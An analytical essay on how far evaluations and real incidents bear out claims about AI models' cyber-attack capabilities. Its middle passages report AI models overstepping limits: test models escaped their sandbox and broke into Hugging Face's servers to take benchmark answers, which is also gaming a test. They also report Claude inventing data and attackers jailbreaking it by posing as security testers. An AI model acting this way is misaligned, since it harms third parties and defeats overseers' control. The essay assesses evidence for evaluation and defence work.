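Anthropic underestimated how quickly its rivals would catch up. According to Axios, Anthropic had expected them to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June as a limited preview, roughly matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and CyScenarioBench. Mythos Preview was a real leap, but its lead over OpenAI lasted less than three months. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

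The question about discovery is still open, but a fairly cheap test could settle it. Hundreds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard now have public fixes, and models trained before April can't have learned about those fixes. A tester could give Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview the unpatched code and the same budget, then count the flaws each one finds and how often it is wrong. The test would also need flaws discovered by people or other companies' models, because a list of only Claude's findings would favour Claude.

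## Did outside evidence bear out OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra met a written definition, so outsiders can compare the evidence with its wording. Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was "a leap" was looser. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires the model to produce working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The attack condition requires it to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

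OpenAI's evidence in September was mostly about the exploit condition and came mostly from its own staff. The best outside evidence came from AISI in December and supports the attack condition. So the rating looks right, although nobody has publicly shown that Astra can break into many hardened products.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced, without publishing any scores, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. The announcement meant only that OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said much the same in February about GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold.

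Less than four weeks later, OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra "meets" the threshold, but didn't specify which condition Astra met. OpenAI's plain-language explanation describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems". This is closest to the exploit condition but easier to satisfy, because it doesn't require that the systems be critical or that the exploits cover every level of severity.

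Most of the benchmarks OpenAI cited can't show that Astra met the exploit condition, because they give the model a known flaw. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may also be partly due to old flaws in its training data. Sandbox Bench is more relevant because nearly all of its flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded there against four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of 14 file parsers, and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic. But OpenAI doesn't rely on such components alone to keep its systems secure, so these results aren't good evidence about hardened targets. The case that Astra met the exploit condition therefore depends mainly on tests that OpenAI's experts supervised.

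### The browser and the operating system

The experts chose widely used, hardened products and told Astra to find unknown flaws and use them to take over each target. They could stop the model for safety reasons and check its results, but not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents.

The browser attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It took 29 hours on a build that lacked some protections and another 12 hours on the official release. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

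These are impressive results against real products, and they fit the terms "zero-day" and "without human intervention" well. The experts intervened once, to change the browser build Astra was targeting, but they left the method to Astra.

The results provide much less evidence about "many". OpenAI mentions "several" supervised evaluations and describes two successes, but it doesn't say how many products Astra tried or how often it failed. Two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in twenty. OpenAI's accounts also differ on how many flaws the operating-system attack used. On 1 September it described a chain of several, while the system card describes an exploit that used one. The discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the success, but outsiders can't check which version is right until OpenAI releases the details.

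### Irregular's results

OpenAI published results from the testing company Irregular in the same system card. The table combines them with figures from Irregular's own account.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
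| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Short exercises, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra was clearly better than Sol at nearly everything except evasion, where it barely improved. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming both models had the same price per token.

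Some of Astra's finds were serious. It discovered an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server, including on the then-latest release. It also took over the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed a further exploit to escape it. A third, less serious find allowed an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them on an up-to-date phone.

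Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the same system card, OpenAI describes successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

### How both results can be true

Conditions in OpenAI's tests were more favourable to Astra than those in Irregular's. For example, Astra could search the web in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's, and published research on a product's defences could save it a lot of work.

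OpenAI's budget was also very large. The browser test ran for 41 hours, and a tester who stopped it after a full day would have recorded a failure. If all 64 subagents worked throughout, that would be about 2,600 agent-hours. Irregular hasn't published its limits, but matching that on each of its 226 challenges would have taken nearly 600,000 agent-hours, so its budget per challenge was almost certainly smaller.

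OpenAI also picked its targets. Its staff needed only a few, and they may have chosen products they thought Astra could break, or ones they knew well enough to judge its work. Irregular's challenges cover a much wider range. If Astra can break some hardened products and not others, a small sample could easily give either result. For example, if it had an independent one-in-five chance of solving each of the seven Elite challenges, it would still fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷).

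OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems and Irregular refers to "fully hardened" ones, but neither company has published a definition. An official browser release with its usual protections might count as hardened for OpenAI but fall short of Irregular's standard. Irregular also doesn't say how many of its 226 challenges had fully hardened targets, so readers can't tell how many of these Astra failed on.

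Irregular's results therefore don't contradict OpenAI's, but they weaken the case that Astra met the exploit condition. Publicly documented successes against hardened software cover one browser and one operating system, fewer than the "many" the condition requires. Irregular added several real products, but its results don't extend to fully hardened ones. On the exploit condition, OpenAI's September evidence supports its August wording, that it couldn't rule out Critical, better than it supports "meets". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. Waiting for a long list of broken products before adding safeguards would have been reckless, but that is a reason to act as if the model were Critical, which the August wording already allowed.

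### The Zero Energy result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models took over the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while Sol never solved it. Help Net Security gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
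| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur.

News reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That matters to defenders but not to the September rating, which was about the older GPT-6 Astra. The more relevant result for the rating is that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 76 per cent would succeed in all 11 less than 5 per cent of the time. But every run took place on the same network, Zero Energy, so the result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra could reliably take over that network and much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on other hardened networks.

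The test matches the attack condition closely. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to recover the password hash of the research division's administrator. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Britain's NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so the models weren't following a path the builders knew about. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) links that conclusion to the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on protected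 targets.

AISI is also unlikely to have designed the range to suit OpenAI's claim. The range took five months to build, and AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it by 10 November, so work must have started by about June, roughly two months before OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reports. OpenAI's September rating was a better guide to Astra's performance than the prediction from AISI, which built the test.

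### A head start and no defenders

A mistake in the network's router made the test easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but they could connect directly to protected internal servers from the start, though they still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", which means the attacker already has a foothold.

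The mistake alone doesn't account for the result, since Sol presumably had the same head start and failed every time. But it does weaken the match with the attack condition, which requires an attack from beginning to end. The Astra models skipped the stage in which an outsider gets in, so Zero Energy doesn't show that they could have completed that stage.

The network was also less protected than a very careful company's would be. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the virtual machines. The security updates dated from before September. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now depend on.

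The range ran automatic protection software on its machines, but no security team monitored it or responded to alarms. That is a serious omission because GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days and had succeeded at only about half of Irregular's evasion exercises. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection only helps if defenders react in time.

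AISI nevertheless treats its results as a lower bound. It thinks better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve performance, and that the models' new behaviour suggests they can do more than it measured. AISI is probably right about the models' ability, but they might succeed less often against a real company, where the attacker might start outside the network and face people trying to stop it.

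Haigh does think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds, and notes that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. His view has little bearing on the rating, because breaking into a poorly protected network wouldn't meet either of OpenAI's conditions.

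### How much the December test confirms

Zero Energy is the strongest outside support for the rating so far. It gave the models a difficult goal on a reasonably hardened network, and its results separated the two models that OpenAI rated Critical from the one it rated High. GPT-6 Astra met the attack condition if "hardened" covers a network with good but incomplete protection and "end-to-end" can include an attack that starts with a foothold. Both readings are reasonable, but someone using a stricter one could still call the case unproven.

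The threshold's wording also makes a Critical rating hard to disprove. Meeting either condition is enough, so if Astra had failed on Zero Energy, OpenAI could have kept the rating by pointing to the browser and the operating system. It could likewise now discount Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets by pointing to Zero Energy. Passing a test is weaker evidence for the rating if OpenAI could have kept the rating after a failure. OpenAI could fix this by stating in advance which condition it thinks a model meets, and how many targets of what kind would count as "many".

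AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, nobody can tell from this range whether Astra was unusually capable in September or just the first model to be rated "Critical". Anthropic's strongest models might have solved the range too.

The exploit condition still needs an outside check, because taking over one company network is weak evidence of how many hardened products a model can break. OpenAI has reported the browser and operating-system flaws to the maintainers. Once it is safe to name the products, OpenAI could publish every target that Astra attempted, including the failures. AISI plans to isolate its network better and to run separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and those that start inside, which would show whether the models can also get in without the head start.

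## What do reports of real attacks reveal about capability?

AISI built Zero Energy as a test, and no security team was watching it. In a real attack, the target is a working organisation with its own staff and its own mistakes. Nobody has planted a flaw or written an answer for a model to memorise. Real incidents therefore provide a separate check on test scores, without most of the errors that affect tests. But nobody controls the conditions or counts the failed attempts.

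Most detailed accounts of real attacks come from AI developers. A victim can see commands arriving on its machines, but only the company running the model can see the prompts, the replies and how often a person stepped in. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and has reasons to make its model look both powerful and well policed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes this to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

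The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, creating a backdoor account, downloading the data and sorting it by intelligence value. A person spent five to 20 minutes on that attack.

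Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests, but didn't say what unit it used. Measured by time, people did at most 14 per cent of the work in either example, which roughly fits. But the estimate seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The case is therefore good evidence that Claude could take over much of a hacking team's routine labour once skilled people had set it up, but weak evidence that it could have run the campaign without them.

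Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic gave no error rate, so readers can't compare Claude's reliability here with its reliability in tests.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's report. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, so that other organisations can look for signs of the same attack. The computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the report had none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and added that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied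 that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

Public indicators would have helped confirm that the campaign took place, but they would have been much weaker evidence of how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, asked which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools, where the model went wrong, and how often people had to intervene. Those questions are more useful for assessing capability, but answering them would require Anthropic to publish parts of its logs.

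Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators of compromise for several cases and, according to the radio station WDBO, includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. In one case, a Russian-speaking group used AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group delivered some of that malware through hotel wifi, a method Microsoft had described in a report two months earlier. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but Anthropic is still the only source for what the AI did.

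### Had the system cards understated the model?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after noticing the campaign and six weeks before announcing it. The model's system card reported that expert testers thought it unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Some readers later took this as proof that system cards understate capability. They argued that an older and presumably weaker model had already carried out most of a real espionage campaign, so Sonnet 4.5 could surely do the same.

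Anyone who had relied on the card's wording would have been surprised by the campaign, though there are some good arguments in Anthropic's defense. People had to approve the move from scouting to attack, and Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic", so Anthropic may not have counted it as mostly autonomous. The attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools, so it may not have counted as advanced either. Anthropic had also noticed the trend, since its summary of the case says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. But the November report says that Claude worked "largely autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with the card.

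Part of the explanation may be that an attacker can choose among many targets. If "a handful" means five, the campaign failed against five of every six targets, and a tester could reasonably call the model unreliable on that basis. But at that success rate, if the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one break-in among 30 targets would be 1 − (5/6)³⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A test of whether a model can reliably break into a given network can miss this danger. The attackers' framework probably mattered too, because Anthropic's testers may not have built anything comparable.

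### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The evidence is better for a case from July 2026, because the victim published its own account. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report by Hugging Face, to which OpenAI contributed.

OpenAI (2026) had been running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found and exploited a zero-day in that server, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions. Using stolen credentials and further zero-days, they found a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and took the solutions from its production database.

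The models both discovered vulnerabilities and developed exploits against live systems, without having the source code or being told where to look. OpenAI concluded that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which is fair for these models. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world, but that was out of date by the end of July.

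However, one success doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI says the models used a substantial amount of computing power just to get online, but not how much. It also hasn't separated Sol's contribution from the prototype's, so the incident can't show what Sol would have managed alone. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which fits Sol's middling results on evasion exercises. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and isolating the test badly. The reduced safeguards also limit what the case shows about criminals, who would face the filters on the public version.

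Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out this attack shouldn't have surprised anyone. Sol could already take over AISI's simulated corporate network in most attempts, and Irregular had seen it discover several zero-days in real products. In other tests, models had chained exploits in much the same way. Epoch AI made this argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was easy to pick out the results that fitted, but those results were older and did point to this ability. Epoch AI concedes that the details would have been hard to predict.

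The incident is most useful as evidence that success on simulated networks could carry over to a working company, which is where the tests were weakest. It was roughly what outside tests would have led people to expect, whereas the earlier espionage campaign had seemed to go beyond what Anthropic's card described. One case of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that tests became more accurate in between.

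### The attacks that nobody reports

A developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, and attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no logs with any developer. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably build something in-house. She suspected that the group in the espionage case wanted to be seen. Whether or not she is right, developers' reports will overrepresent attackers who were careless or didn't mind being discovered.

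Open-weight models are also capable enough for this gap to matter. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. It never achieved a full takeover on ExploitBench, so it probably gave hidden attackers less exploit capability than the best closed models would have.

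Developers publish the striking cases from the misuse they detect. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". In one, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That shows what a determined user could get from a model, but not how often this happens. Anthropic also says that none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying. Reported attacks therefore provide little evidence about Anthropic's strongest models, either because the safeguards worked or because Anthropic didn't detect the misuse.

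*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a network. These figures reflect what attackers asked Claude to do, so the low figure for moving between machines doesn't mean that Claude was bad at it. The sample also isn't random, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

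They also found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second, though they admit that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. That is conceivable, because the second period began around the time Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign and expanded its detection in response. But the accounts' activity also shifted towards work inside victims' networks, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

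### Was it the AI?

Investigators who find an attack may still be unable to tell what part AI played. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent had attacked it, but Willison notes that the company said in its first disclosure, on 16 July, that it still didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI's announcement five days later settled the question publicly, but a criminal wouldn't have come forward.

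Stolen access makes it harder to identify the person behind an attack. One political hacker in Anthropic's September report worked for a month entirely on other customers' stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from those customers, though Anthropic could still see what Claude was doing. Investigators without Anthropic's logs face another difficulty. AI-written code and messages lack the personal habits that analysts use to recognise a group, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS.

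We can know that an attacker used AI without knowing how much difference it made. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and refine exploits. The attacker was already capable and directed every stage. CSIS believes AI let the attacker do far more than would otherwise have been possible. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun the breach without AI, so the case is weaker evidence of uplift than a randomised trial.

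### What do independent sources show?

Crime statistics don't depend on developers' logs, but they provide little evidence about hacking. In its report for 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in online crime losses reported by SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). About 70 per cent of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which adds that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell that a voice or a profile was fake. These figures are evidence about fraud, which criminals could commit using a model that is useless at breaking into computers.

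Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, says that known software flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time in the study's 19 years, accounting for about 31 per cent of breaches. AI might have contributed by helping attackers exploit flaws before companies patched them, but the figure doesn't separate AI's effect from the effect of slow patching. News Times (2026) quotes Verizon's view that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that it automated techniques defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon warned that this might soon be out of date.

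Verizon's findings on AI are not fully independent of Anthropic's, because the two companies worked on them together. One of these findings, quoted by TechTarget, is that fewer than 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted actions used uncommon techniques. If Verizon and Anthropic agree about how attackers use AI, that is partly because they were looking at the same accounts.

The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 per cent in 2025. As worded, the figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not AI made a difference. CSIS adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods.

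In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues tried to separate the trend in each type of attack from AI's part in it.

| Type of threat | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | AI's probable part |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of attacks | Rising | Contributed, but probably secondary to other causes |

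An independent report found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in attacks, but couldn't determine whether this had increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Its evidence on adoption came mainly from incident and threat-intelligence reports, which rarely provide enough evidence to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The report also cited Anthropic's 80 to 90 per cent estimate, but citing the figure doesn't confirm it.

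Government assessments are more recent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC said in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it in 18 months. None of them finished it, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. In November, Martin cited the same agency in reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which is more direct evidence of what attackers do than results from a simulation.

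The FBI, Verizon and CrowdStrike figures and the trends in the safety report were all compiled before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they can't show whether the models released since then have changed the pattern of attacks. If the FBI keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish its first figures for 2026 in spring 2027.
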